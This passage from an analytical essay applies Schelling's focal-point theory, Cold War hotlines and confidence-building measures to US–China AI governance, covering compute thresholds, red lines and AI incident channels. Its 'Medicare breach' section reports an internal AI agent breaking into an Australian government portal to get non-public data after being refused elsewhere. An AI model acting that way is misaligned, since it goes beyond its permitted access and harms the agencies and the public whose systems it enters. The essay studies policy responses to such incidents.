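These results weaken the case for limits that rest on silence alone, but the players were strangers who met once and could not speak, whereas governments watch each other for years and can make public proposals. In an experiment by Cooper and colleagues, also described by Isoni and colleagues, pairs reached one particular player's preferred outcome in 19 percent of cases when neither could communicate. When that player could send a single non-binding message, the figure rose to 96 percent. A one-sided proposal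 can therefore help people with opposed interests coordinate, though on terms that suit whoever makes it.

### Why "no gas" held

Schelling concluded from these games that the parties to a limited war need terms that differ from the alternatives in kind, because a difference of degree gives them no obvious place to stop. His example was poison gas in the Second World War. "Some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and against whom. The armies might have allowed gas only for defenders, or only against soldiers, and such a rule might have been fairer than a complete ban. But each side could only guess which rule the other had in mind, and "no gas" was the easiest to guess.

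A sharp line also makes a small breach riskier. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a side gains 1 from a breach and loses 20 if the limit collapses. If the breach crosses a line that everyone recognises, the chance of collapse may be 90 percent, which makes the expected loss 18, so the side holds back. If the limit is only a point on a scale, going slightly over it may carry a 2 percent chance of collapse and an expected loss of 0.4, which is less than the gain. The same is true of the next small breach, so both sides may slide past a limit that neither wanted to lose.

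Even a clear limit needs the threat of retaliation to hold. Japan used gas against Chinese troops, who could not respond in kind, while powers that could retaliate with gas did not use it against each other.

The Korean War had several unwritten limits at once. The United States used no atomic weapons and did not bomb air bases in China. According to Schelling's (2005) Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Chinese aircraft based in Manchuria touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to bomb American targets, so that their raids formally began in Korea. The land is much the same on both sides of the Yalu River, which marks the Chinese border, but both governments knew that an army that crossed the river would have no obvious place to stop inside China.

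There was no such boundary between smaller and larger nuclear weapons. By the end of the Eisenhower administration, engineers could make them weaker than the largest conventional bombs, and planners could vary their targets and means of delivery almost continuously. Schelling concluded that the only limit both sides could recognise was no use at all, even of small weapons whose effects alone might suggest they were just artillery, because no size or target stood out. Nitze's objection to Schelling's Berlin memo, quoted in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, rests on the same difficulty.

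In 1953 John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, told colleagues that they must "remove the taboo" on nuclear weapons. In 1955 Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use them on military targets as one would use a bullet, but neither man ever used one. In 1964 President Johnson cited nineteen years of non-use as a reason why using one would be a political decision of the highest order. The Soviet government officially denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, yet it spent heavily on aircraft to drop conventional bombs, a capability that would have been useless in a war certain to become nuclear. Schelling thought that East and West were practicing real arms control by both investing in conventional forces, even though the Soviets denied taking part.

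Focal points better explain why the non-use of nuclear weapons lasted than why it began. When the Korean War started in 1950, there was no tradition to protect, and Schelling did not recall American officials worrying much that using the weapons would prevent one from forming. British objections and the successful landing at Inchon, which relieved the trapped American and South Korean forces, mattered more. Fear of retaliation also grew with the Soviet arsenal, so we cannot tell from the record how much restraint came from the tradition. The Soviet war in Afghanistan is better evidence of the tradition's effect, because the enemy had no nuclear weapons and Moscow still accepted a humiliating failure without using its own.

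People who valued the line between nuclear and conventional explosives defended it even against exceptions that looked harmless. In the 1970s engineers proposed generating electricity by detonating tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. American arms controllers rejected the idea almost without argument, because even useful nuclear explosions would accustom the world to them. Schelling had noted in 1960 that a government that wanted the freedom to use nuclear weapons could deliberately erode the distinction by digging canals and harbours with "nuclear dynamite".

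A limit is more likely to hold if it distinguishes between kinds of conduct rather than amounts, and if both sides can state it in a few words. Each side must also be able to detect a breach by the other in order to respond to it. Each time a side has a reason to break the limit and does not, the precedent strengthens it.

### Thresholds measured in computation

The best-known thresholds in AI law are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. In the United States, President Biden's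 executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same figure in a law that took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

These measures let companies exceed the number but require those that do to answer questions, and a rough figure is good enough for that. A ban on training models beyond 10²⁶ operations would need a much more precise figure.

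The number is round, which is one quality of a focal point. Schelling asked 41 people to name a sum of money, which they would all receive if they all named the same one. Of these, 38 chose a power of ten, but they chose several different powers, with 12 choosing $1,000,000. Legislators have similarly set precedents for two round numbers, one ten times the other, and nothing about the technology makes either a natural place to stop.

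A limit on training operations also loses its meaning as algorithms improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train would take 10²⁵ after 27 months and 10²⁴ after another 27. A cap that stopped dangerous models when governments agreed on it would let equally dangerous ones through a few years later, even if nobody cheated.

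Training is also only part of what makes a model capable. A developer can let a finished model compute for longer before it answers, or train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Lawmakers can count some of this, and California includes later fine-tuning in its total, but each addition makes the rule harder to state and leaves more room to argue about what counts.

Governments could lower the cap as methods improve, but it would then lose what made it a focal point. Schelling observed that a negotiator who retreats from 60 percent to 50 can dig in there, while one who retreats to 49 looks as if he will keep sliding. Similarly, a cap that regulators revise every year looks as if it will keep moving. It could still work under a treaty with an agreed formula and a body to apply it, but not as an unspoken understanding.

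A binding cap would also affect the two countries unequally. The United States has most of the world's advanced computing clusters, so it would give up more than a country with less compute but efficient methods. Each government would have a preferred number, as each player in the unequal games had a preferred letter. Neither could see the other's total from outside, and whether inspectors could check it is a separate problem.

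### Red lines and successors

Limits on what AI may do are closer in form to "no gas". In March 2024, Western and Chinese scientists meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out cyberattacks that cause serious losses. But "substantially" and "serious" are again matters of degree. A model that explains how viruses spread helps medical students and also slightly helps someone planning a biological attack, and there is no obvious point at which such help becomes substantial.

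The line on biological weapons is still the stronger of the two, because most states have already renounced such weapons by treaty and no respectable business depends on making them. A line against finding ways into other people's software is less likely to hold. Anthropic's Mythos model found its flaw in OpenBSD through work that defenders also want, so companies and governments have good reasons to build systems that come close to the line. That makes such work harder to dismiss than generating electricity from nuclear explosions, which arms controllers could reject because hardly anyone needed it.

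AI building its successors is a matter of degree, although a ban on it sounds like a difference in kind. AI already writes code for the companies that develop it, and its share of the work can grow from suggesting a line of code to designing an experiment to running the whole project. Two governments might both endorse the ban but set the threshold at different points. "No AI in AI research" would be clear, but companies passed that limit before anyone tried to defend it. "No training run without a person's approval" is also clear, but a company could satisfy it with a manager who approves everything.

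The better limit would be a distinct event that no developer has yet reached, such as an AI system designing and training a model from start to finish. This limit would preserve a record of non-use, but a violation would take place on a company's own computers, and the rival might learn of it only from the results. The limit would also affect the two sides unequally, because a leading country that expects automated research to make its advantage permanent would give up a great deal, while the country behind would mostly gain.

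Agreeing on a limit without discussion is also harder when several candidates are well known. Gneezy and Rottenstreich offered players two obscure American presidents and the Chinese city of Tianjin, and 64 percent chose Tianjin, the odd one out. When the presidents were Lincoln and Washington, only 22 percent chose Tianjin, and the choices were scattered. People who work on AI already know compute thresholds and several red lines well, so a clearer limit may attract little attention unless a government publicly proposes it.

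### Human control of nuclear launch

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Of the candidate limits for AI, this one best fits the theory of focal points. Human and machine control differ in kind rather than degree, a person can state the limit in a sentence, and it preserves a practice dating to 1945. It also forbids little that either government wants to do, so neither has much reason to hold out for a different limit.

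This limit is hard to verify because an outsider cannot see whether a person or a program makes the decision, and a breach might become apparent only after a launch. It also covers only the last step, the decision to launch. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) lists intelligence analysis, decision support and targeting recommendations among the military uses of AI. A president could keep full authority to launch while relying on software for everything he knows about the attack.

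The statements of 2026 are broader and less focal. After Xi visited the White House in September, China said in its account that "AI must be kept under human control", while the United States announced a dialogue and a channel for incidents involving "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's name for AI. The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). "Control" over AI in general is less specific than control over a launch decision, which is a single act. It could mean anything from approving each action to being able to switch a system off, so both governments can endorse the phrase without changing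 anything they do.

Lonergan argues that the 2026 measures are not arms control, because they restrain neither country's AI development and have no means of enforcement. Schelling would not have required enforcement, since he counted the unacknowledged build-up of conventional forces in Europe as arms control. But both sides had spent heavily on those forces. A comparable sign would be spending to keep people in the chain of command, for instance on warning systems that give them more time to decide. The two presidents' words are not evidence of such spending.

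### "Schelling points" and "Schelling fences"

Writers on LessWrong use "Schelling point" for almost anything that people converge on without arranging it, such as a meeting place or a customary date. Alexander (2012), in *Fences on a slippery (snowy) slope*, a post that first appeared on LessWrong, added the "Schelling fence". In its main example, Gandhi can earn a million dollars for each pill he takes, but every pill makes him slightly more willing to commit murder. Each pill also weakens his objection to the next, so he may go on until he becomes someone he would once have abhorred. His remedy is to choose a limit in advance, say five pills, and bind himself to it, perhaps by telling a friend to destroy his most valued possessions if he takes a sixth.

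A fence at five pills has no special merit over one at four or six, and it protects Gandhi only because he treats it as different. Schelling made the same argument about the river, and it is useful to an AI company that fears it will relax its safety rules a little with every new model.

But Gandhi has no opponent. His later self may want a looser rule, but his earlier self can enforce the stricter one by arranging the penalty first. Neither Washington nor Beijing can bind the other that way. Alexander comes closer to Schelling in a later example, where many small religious groups defend a common line against a hostile bloc of atheists. The line holds because the groups share an enemy that far outnumbers any one of them but not all of them together.

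The borrowed terms mostly leave out bargaining between parties with opposed interests, which is why Schelling studied focal points. Some LessWrong contributors have discussed his games with unequal prizes, but in everyday use, "Schelling point" refers to cases where people care only about matching. In Schelling's account, a focal point also decides who gets the larger share, so each side tries to shape which option looks obvious. A negotiator who dislikes the emerging answer, he wrote, can add competing definitions and data until it no longer stands out. In one of his games, most players divided a tax bill in proportion to their incomes, but when he added details about family size and spending habits, they mostly split it equally. A government that dislikes a proposed limit on AI could use the same tactic by asking for a more careful definition of "training", "autonomous" or "control".

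## Hotlines and agreements on incidents

Unspoken limits hold only if each side reads the other's conduct correctly, and an accident can look like a deliberate breach. A stray missile may at first look the same on radar as one aimed at a city. A hotline lets a government ask its rival about an alarming event, or explain one before the rival draws its own conclusion. In the surprise-attack model, a convincing explanation raises *p*, the estimated chance that the rival will hold its fire. This helps when neither side wants war and events are moving too fast for embassies, but a government that intends to attack can use the same line to lie.

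### Washington and Moscow after Cuba

Kennedy and Khrushchev had no hotline during the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet embassy in Washington sent its cables by telegraph messenger. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) quotes the ambassador, who recalled praying that the messenger would not stop to chat with a girl on the way. Khrushchev's long letter of 26 October, which offered a way out, took about twelve hours to reach Washington in readable form. A harsher letter arrived before Kennedy had answered, and his advisers had to guess whether Khrushchev had changed his mind or lost control. When Khrushchev gave way on 28 October, he had Moscow radio broadcast his reply because that was faster than sending it.

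The American and Soviet governments both included better communications in their 1962 disarmament plans, but Moscow would not agree to that part separately, according to *Hot Line Agreements* by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington proposed a communications link as a separate measure, and in June 1963 they signed a short *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963). Kennedy (1963) called the link "a limited but practical step forward".

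The hotline between Moscow and Washington carried only text, over a telegraph circuit with a radio circuit as backup. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, and each gave the other four of its own teleprinter sets so that messages would arrive in the sender's language. Writing avoids hurried oral translation, leaves a record and gives the recipient time to consult before answering. Each government promised to keep the link working continuously and to deliver messages promptly to its leader, but neither promised to reply. The American proposal had deliberately left open which emergencies would justify using the link.

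The line's first real test came in June 1967, when Israel went to war with its Arab neighbours. According to FAS, the United States used it to keep Moscow from misreading the movements of the American fleet in the Mediterranean. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, and President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American carrier aircraft were flying to the area only to investigate. Soviet officers tracking them might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war. Two days later Kosygin used the line to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria, and Johnson sent the fleet closer to the Syrian coast. Leaders also used the line after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when it could achieve little because the invasion was not a misunderstanding. Ruhl concedes that the overall effect of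 hotlines is hard to judge, since most crisis messages are secret and nobody can know how a crisis would have gone without the line.

The Accidents Measures Agreement of September 1971 obliged each side to send the other certain messages, which the 1963 memorandum had not done. Each side had to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war, and it had to try to make the weapon harmless. It also had to report unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if they could create such a risk, and to give advance notice of missile launches that would go beyond its territory in the other's direction. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, either side could ask the other for information. The agreement made the hotline the main channel for urgent messages.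 On the same day, the two governments agreed to add satellite circuits to it, partly because they doubted that the existing link would survive an emergency.

The duty to report interference is unusual because it falls on the apparent victim. A government whose warning radar goes blank may suspect that the other side is about to attack. Reporting the fault reveals a weakness, but it gives the other side a chance to explain before anyone acts on the suspicion.

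Messages between capitals were too slow to help a ship's captain avoid an imminent collision. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other closely and aimed their guns at each other, and in May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 gave officers rules to apply on the spot. Ships watching a formation had to stay far enough away not to hamper it or risk a collision. Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship, and pilots had to avoid mock attacks. Captains had to signal their manoeuvres in an agreed code. The agreement set no minimum distances and did not limit the size of either fleet.

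Once a year, officers from the American and Soviet navies met to review the incidents since their last meeting. They had a professional interest in avoiding collisions, and because they met in private, they had no audience to impress. They kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had damaged most other contacts between the two countries. Serious incidents became rarer. The rules could restrain reckless captains but could not stop a captain who had orders to collide. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that had entered Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea to assert a right of passage.

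This agreement has supporters in both the United States and China. An American national commission on AI proposed a version of it for autonomous weapons, and Ruhl notes that Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, has cited it as a model for managing competition between the two countries.

### Unanswered calls between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and one between their militaries since 2008. The military hotline reportedly helped in 2020, when American officials learned that Chinese commanders feared a surprise American attack before the presidential election. General Mark Milley, the top American officer, is said to have assured his Chinese counterpart that he would call before any attack.

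In other crises, American officials could not get through to their Chinese counterparts. After a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan in April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach a senior Chinese official. China broke off several regular military talks in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. These included a maritime safety meeting much like the yearly review under the 1972 agreement. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, and his ministry said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for one.

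Some of this silence may come from how China makes decisions. An officer who answers the hotline may have no authority to say anything until party leaders have agreed on a position, and a better phone connection would not change that.

A country can also gain leverage by not answering a hotline. American ships and aircraft patrol near China's coast, and China wants them to leave. A dependable hotline makes the patrols safer and therefore easier to continue. Suppose, with invented figures, that a patrol is worth 2 to the United States and a clash would mean a loss of 100. If a working line keeps the chance of a clash at 1 percent, the expected loss is 1 and the patrol is worthwhile. If nobody answers and the chance rises to 3 percent, the expected loss is 3 and the United States does better to stay away. China may therefore gain by not answering, although both countries face the higher risk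 if the patrol goes ahead. Better equipment cannot solve this problem, because the silent side's leverage comes from the danger that the line would reduce.

The Soviet Union had less reason to behave this way at sea, since its ships sailed all over the world and were as exposed to collisions as American ones. AI may be closer to the Soviet case, because American and Chinese companies both build agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that could reach the other country's networks. But Beijing could still decide that American fear of an incident is useful in bargaining over chips.

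### The AI incident channel of 2026

In September 2026, a group of American and Chinese security experts, whose meetings inform official talks, warned that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation. Leaders could then have minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). The group's proposals included a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI (The Jerusalem Post, *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*).

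Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a narrower measure to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, describes it as a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. The proposal left out export controls on chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*), which made it easier to discuss. Within a week both governments announced an agreement. The White House called the result a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", while China referred to incidents related to AI. The two sides also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*).

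Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was then unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to report. In remarks that the Treasury released on 11 November, Bessent added that each government would promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, but he gave no start date and did not explain how officials would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

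In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent describes the Shenzhen summit on 19 November. His account covers chips, trade and human control of military decisions but contains no terms for the incident channel. The two presidents planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

| | What officials had announced | What they had not specified |
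|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A serious incident involving a country's own models | How much harm counts, and whether near misses do |
| Operator | A direct link between the two governments | Which office staffs it, and whether someone is always on duty |
| Response time | Prompt notice | A deadline, or any duty to reply |
| Scope | Advanced AI | Whether it covers military systems, or harm to third countries |

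It is harder to say which AI models are a country's own than which missiles are. Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download. If a criminal in a third country uses one to attack an American hospital, the developer may not know about it, and the Chinese government may not think it has to report the incident.

The 1963 hotline worked without precise rules for when to use it because a leader in a crisis knows that there is one. An AI incident may begin as an entry in a company's security log, and the official who receives it needs a rule for deciding whether to alert Beijing. An AI hotline therefore needs something like the list of events in the 1971 agreement. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November...* (2026) summarises Christopher LaRoche's warning that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

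*Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) considers the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers as a possible model for the operator. The centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to create in 1987, exchange short, formatted notices around the clock. Al-Sayed thinks settling the format of such notices could push governments to work out the technical and organisational questions they have so far avoided.

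Who runs the channel also affects whether it would stay open during a dispute. China's commerce ministry said that the first AI dialogue was part of the two countries' economic and trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. If trade officials run the incident channel, Beijing could easily suspend it in the next dispute over chips. A channel run by a technical office with its own regular meetings, like those of the two navies, would be more likely to stay open.

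### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia shows how much can happen before one government has anything to tell another. In the early hours of 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events that followed, using documents that the Australian government gave to parliament.

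OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later during a daily inbox check. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

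| Period | Length | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record | up to 54 days | Detection by the company |
| Internal record to OpenAI's email | at least 29 days | Disclosure by the company |
| Email to the prime minister's office | 9 days | A fast route within the Australian government |

Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure. Albanese said that no personal information was believed to be affected, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

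A hotline between Washington and Canberra could not have helped during the first of these periods, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach. It could have helped during the second only if OpenAI had told the American government. If the company had done so on 12 August, and Washington had called Canberra the same day, Albanese's office would have known 38 days sooner. During the last nine days, a known address with an official on duty would have been much better than a public inbox, but OpenAI could have used it without Washington's help.

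Al-Sayed therefore argues that a channel modelled on the nuclear centres is pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies. The nuclear centres send notices about missiles that governments own, whereas AI companies decide what to look for in their own systems and mostly decide what to disclose. American federal rules rely heavily on voluntary cooperation. California's law gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but it defines such incidents mostly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so the theft of some health statistics would probably not qualify. A useful domestic rule would require companies to report any unauthorised entry into a foreign government's systems within a day or so of discovering it, whatever the damage.

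Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect Washington of attacking its health statistics. If the portal had been Chinese, security staff there might have found the intrusion first and traced it to an American company that works with the American government. A hotline would then have been more useful for Beijing to ask questions than for Washington to give notice. Washington would have had to admit it knew nothing, but it could have asked OpenAI to stop the agent and search its records. OpenAI would have known the target and the hour, which would have made the search far easier than reviewing billions of runs.

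### Showing that it was an accident

One objection is that Beijing would have no reason to believe the answer without other evidence, because a government that had ordered the intrusion would also blame a runaway agent. An AI incident channel might even give spies a cover story.

But a caller can support its explanation with evidence. OpenAI's email explained how the agent had made the server carry out instructions without a password, and listed what the agent had read. A spy would be reluctant to reveal the flaw, because the victim could then fix it. The Australians could also test the flaw for themselves. But they could not tell from their own servers what OpenAI had instructed the agent to do, so the evidence was incomplete.

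Incomplete evidence can be enough, because the recipient only has to decide whether to retaliate. Suppose Chinese officials find an intrusion and put the chance that Washington ordered it at 40 percent. They expect an innocent government to call with full details nine times out of ten, and a guilty one to do so two times out of ten. In 100 such cases, the 40 deliberate intrusions would produce 8 calls and the 60 accidents would produce 54. A call therefore lowers their estimate of the chance that the attack was deliberate to 8 in 62, or about 13 percent. In the earlier sabotage example, waiting was the better choice under Ellsberg's formula while the risk was below 25 percent. By that standard, the call would change the decision from retaliating to waiting. It would not be enough if retaliation were so easy that the limit fell to 5 percent.

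Once a channel exists, silence also becomes evidence. In this example, 38 cases produce no call and 32 of them are deliberate, so silence raises the suspicion that a case was deliberate to 84 percent. That inference is sound only if Washington knows what American companies know. If Washington learns of an accident in time in only three cases out of ten, it will fail to call after about 44 of the 60 accidents, and silence should leave the suspicion at 42 percent, close to where it started. If Beijing assumes that Washington must have known, it could make the disastrous mistake of treating an accident as deliberate. A new channel carries this risk until companies have to report accidents quickly.

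Another reply is to make the response depend less on intent. The Incidents at Sea rules forbade a captain to aim guns at a passing ship, whether or not he meant to fire. A similar rule for AI could require a country to stop any agent that enters a foreign government's systems, hand over the technical details and help with repairs. This would make the cover story less useful, because a spy who blamed a runaway agent would have to give up the access. The rule could also discourage companies from admitting intrusions, so the penalty would have to be heavier when the victim discovers the intrusion first.

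None of these replies works well for an intrusion into nuclear command systems, because leaders may have no time to study logs. Al-Sayed points out that American nuclear policy leaves open a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks, possibly including cyberattacks. The experts who proposed the hotline also wanted nuclear systems to be off limits to AI interference. Companies can support that limit by blocking their agents' access to these systems before a test begins, which protects both countries even if nobody answers the hotline.

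## Confidence-building measures

Confidence-building measures are steps, such as notice, observation or information exchange, that show intentions without limiting capabilities. Governments can prevent some alarms by telling each other beforehand what they are about to do. An army that announces its exercises keeps all its tanks and could still attack with them, whereas a treaty limit on tanks would leave it with fewer. Hotlines, which help once something alarming has happened, are also confidence-building measures. All these measures count as arms control in Schelling and Halperin's broad sense.

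### How routine notice exposes a surprise

An army preparing to invade looks much like one on a large exercise, because both move tens of thousands of troops and their supplies towards a border. According to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), governments in Cold War Europe wanted to stop either alliance from using an exercise as cover for a surprise attack. If armies routinely announce their exercises, a large unannounced movement stands out.

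Suppose that one large troop concentration in a hundred is preparation for an attack, and that seven attackers in ten don't announce theirs, to preserve surprise. If armies announce 95 percent of their harmless exercises, an unannounced concentration has about a 12 percent chance of being preparation for an attack. If they announce only half, the chance is 1.4 percent, barely above the 1 percent it would be with no announcements at all. The warning therefore depends on armies routinely announcing harmless exercises in years when nobody is planning a war.

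In this example, three attackers in ten do give notice, and their neighbour puts the risk at only 0.3 percent. Critics of the early European measures worried about this case, in which a government announces an exercise, even invites observers, and then attacks. In *East–West Confidence-Building*, Darilek (1998) argues that inspection puts the attacker in a "double bind". If the attacker lets inspectors in, it may have to disrupt its preparations to hide them, and the inspectors may discover them anyway. Keeping inspectors out gives up surprise, because the refusal serves as a warning.

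### Helsinki, Stockholm and Vienna

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), later the OSCE, brought together 35 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union. Neither superpower much wanted confidence-building measures. Neutral European countries pressed for them, partly because the two alliances had left them out of separate talks on troop cuts. According to a declassified American document published by Unredacted (2014), a proposal for 60 days' notice of major manoeuvres met a counter-offer of 5 days, and the governments settled on 21. In the Helsinki Final Act of August 1975, the CSCE states agreed to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops, but only on "a voluntary basis" and with no means of checking compliance.

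Wolfgang Richter, a retired German colonel writing for the OSCE, counts 72 large manoeuvres that governments announced between 1975 and 1986. Governments let observers into 47 of them, under tight restrictions. In 1981 the Soviet Union staged large exercises near Poland to intimidate a reform movement there, so advance notice could not have made them reassuring.

The CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986) made the rules much stricter.

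| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises that required notice | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Length of notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Observers | At the host's discretion | Compulsory invitation at 17,000 troops |
| Soviet territory covered | A 250-kilometre strip along its European borders | Everything west of the Urals |
| Inspection | None | Up to three a year in each country, with no right of refusal |

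A government that doubted another's compliance could name an area it wanted to inspect. The host had to answer within 24 hours and admit up to four inspectors within 36, even if it disputed the reasons for the inspection. The inspectors then had 48 hours to inspect the area from the ground or the air. Each November, governments also exchanged calendars of the next year's exercises. Any exercise with more than 40,000 troops had to be in the calendar, and any with more than 75,000 had to be announced a year before that. These rules restricted military exercises but still set no limit on the size of armies.

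The Stockholm rules had gaps. Hosts could keep inspectors out of military installations and other sensitive points. A government that called an exercise without warning its own troops had to give notice only when the exercise began and invite observers only if it lasted more than 72 hours. Darilek points out that a government could still use such an exercise to frighten a neighbour during a crisis.

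The Vienna Document of 1990 replaced the Stockholm rules, and governments have revised it four times since. The current version, from 2011, covers 57 states. It lowers the threshold for notice to 9,000 troops and adds exchanges of information on forces, defence policy and budgets. Davis reports in *The Russia–Ukraine War and conventional arms control in Europe* that NATO complained that Russia split large exercises into parts of fewer than 13,000 troops, the level at which it would have had to admit observers.

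The months before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine were a hard test of the theory. Russia accepted a Swiss inspection in May 2021, after a first build-up, but turned down a Latvian one in January 2022, reportedly citing Covid-19. When the Baltic states asked Belarus to explain a joint exercise with Russia, Belarus replied that the exercise was too small to report. On 11 February, Ukraine formally asked Russia to explain its troop movements. Russia let the 48-hour deadline pass and stayed away from the emergency meetings that followed. By then it had about 190,000 troops around Ukraine, and it attacked on 24 February.

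Russia's refusals were a warning, as Darilek's double bind predicts, and Davis credits the Vienna Document with drawing attention to the build-up. But satellites had already shown the troops, so the refusals added less than they would have in 1986. The Covid-19 excuse weakened the signal further, because a government with nothing to hide might have given the same excuse. A government that has decided on war can also accept the loss of surprise if it expects to win without it. Russia stopped implementing the document altogether in March 2022, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025), though many other states still use it among themselves.

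### Cause or consequence of better relations?

Krepon (1998), in *Conflict Avoidance, Confidence-Building, and Peacemaking*, credits confidence-building measures with "an essential role" in improving relations between East and West. Fisher (1998), however, writes in *The Preconditions of Confidence-Building* that nobody has clearly established a causal link. The measures may have changed how each side saw the other, helped along a change that was already under way, or made no difference.

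The order of events mostly favours the sceptics. Relations got worse after Helsinki, with the invasion of Afghanistan and the threats against Poland. At Stockholm, delegates spent the first eighteen months arguing over whether to adopt concrete measures or mostly declarations (U.S. Department of State, 1986). The outcome was in doubt until late summer 1986, when the Soviet Union signalled that it would accept inspectors on its soil. By then Gorbachev had begun to change Soviet policy, and Richter concludes that governments could strengthen the measures only once they had a general understanding about détente. Even with the measures in force, exercises remained a source of conflict, according to *Is security still the chiefest enemy?* (2024). Marie-France Desjardins, in *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures*, argues that supporters have oversold confidence-building measures, since they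 take as much painstaking negotiation as other ways of managing security.

This evidence counts against the claim that notice and inspection turn enemies into partners. It is weak evidence on whether they prevent a war that neither side wants, because nobody can count the misunderstandings that did not happen. The measures were also useful after 1986, whether or not they caused the thaw, because a government that has changed course can use them to prove it. Western governments had good reason to doubt Gorbachev's intentions, and observers at exercises in 1987 could confirm that the armies were complying.

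A scare can also lead rivals to adopt confidence-building measures, as the Cuban missile crisis led to the hotline. Fisher collects preconditions for such measures from other researchers, including some direct contact, leaders strong enough to win support at home, and a shared sense that the present situation is uncomfortable. In 2026, Washington and Beijing have direct contact and probably have strong enough leaders. A shared sense of discomfort is doubtful if Beijing thinks American nervousness gives it leverage.

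### Proposals for AI

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed confidence-building measures for military AI in *AI and International Stability* (2021), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They thought talk of an AI arms race was overblown and worried more about a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which each military fields poorly tested systems because it expects its rival to do so. They also feared that in a tense encounter an autonomous vehicle would keep following its programming where a human officer would hold back. They wanted governments to agree on standards for sharing information and giving notice about military AI. Their more specific proposals included rules for encounters between autonomous craft, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

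Two years later, OpenAI and a security research group at Berkeley held a workshop on the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, list the six measures that participants identified:

- crisis hotlines
- sharing information about incidents
- published documentation of models
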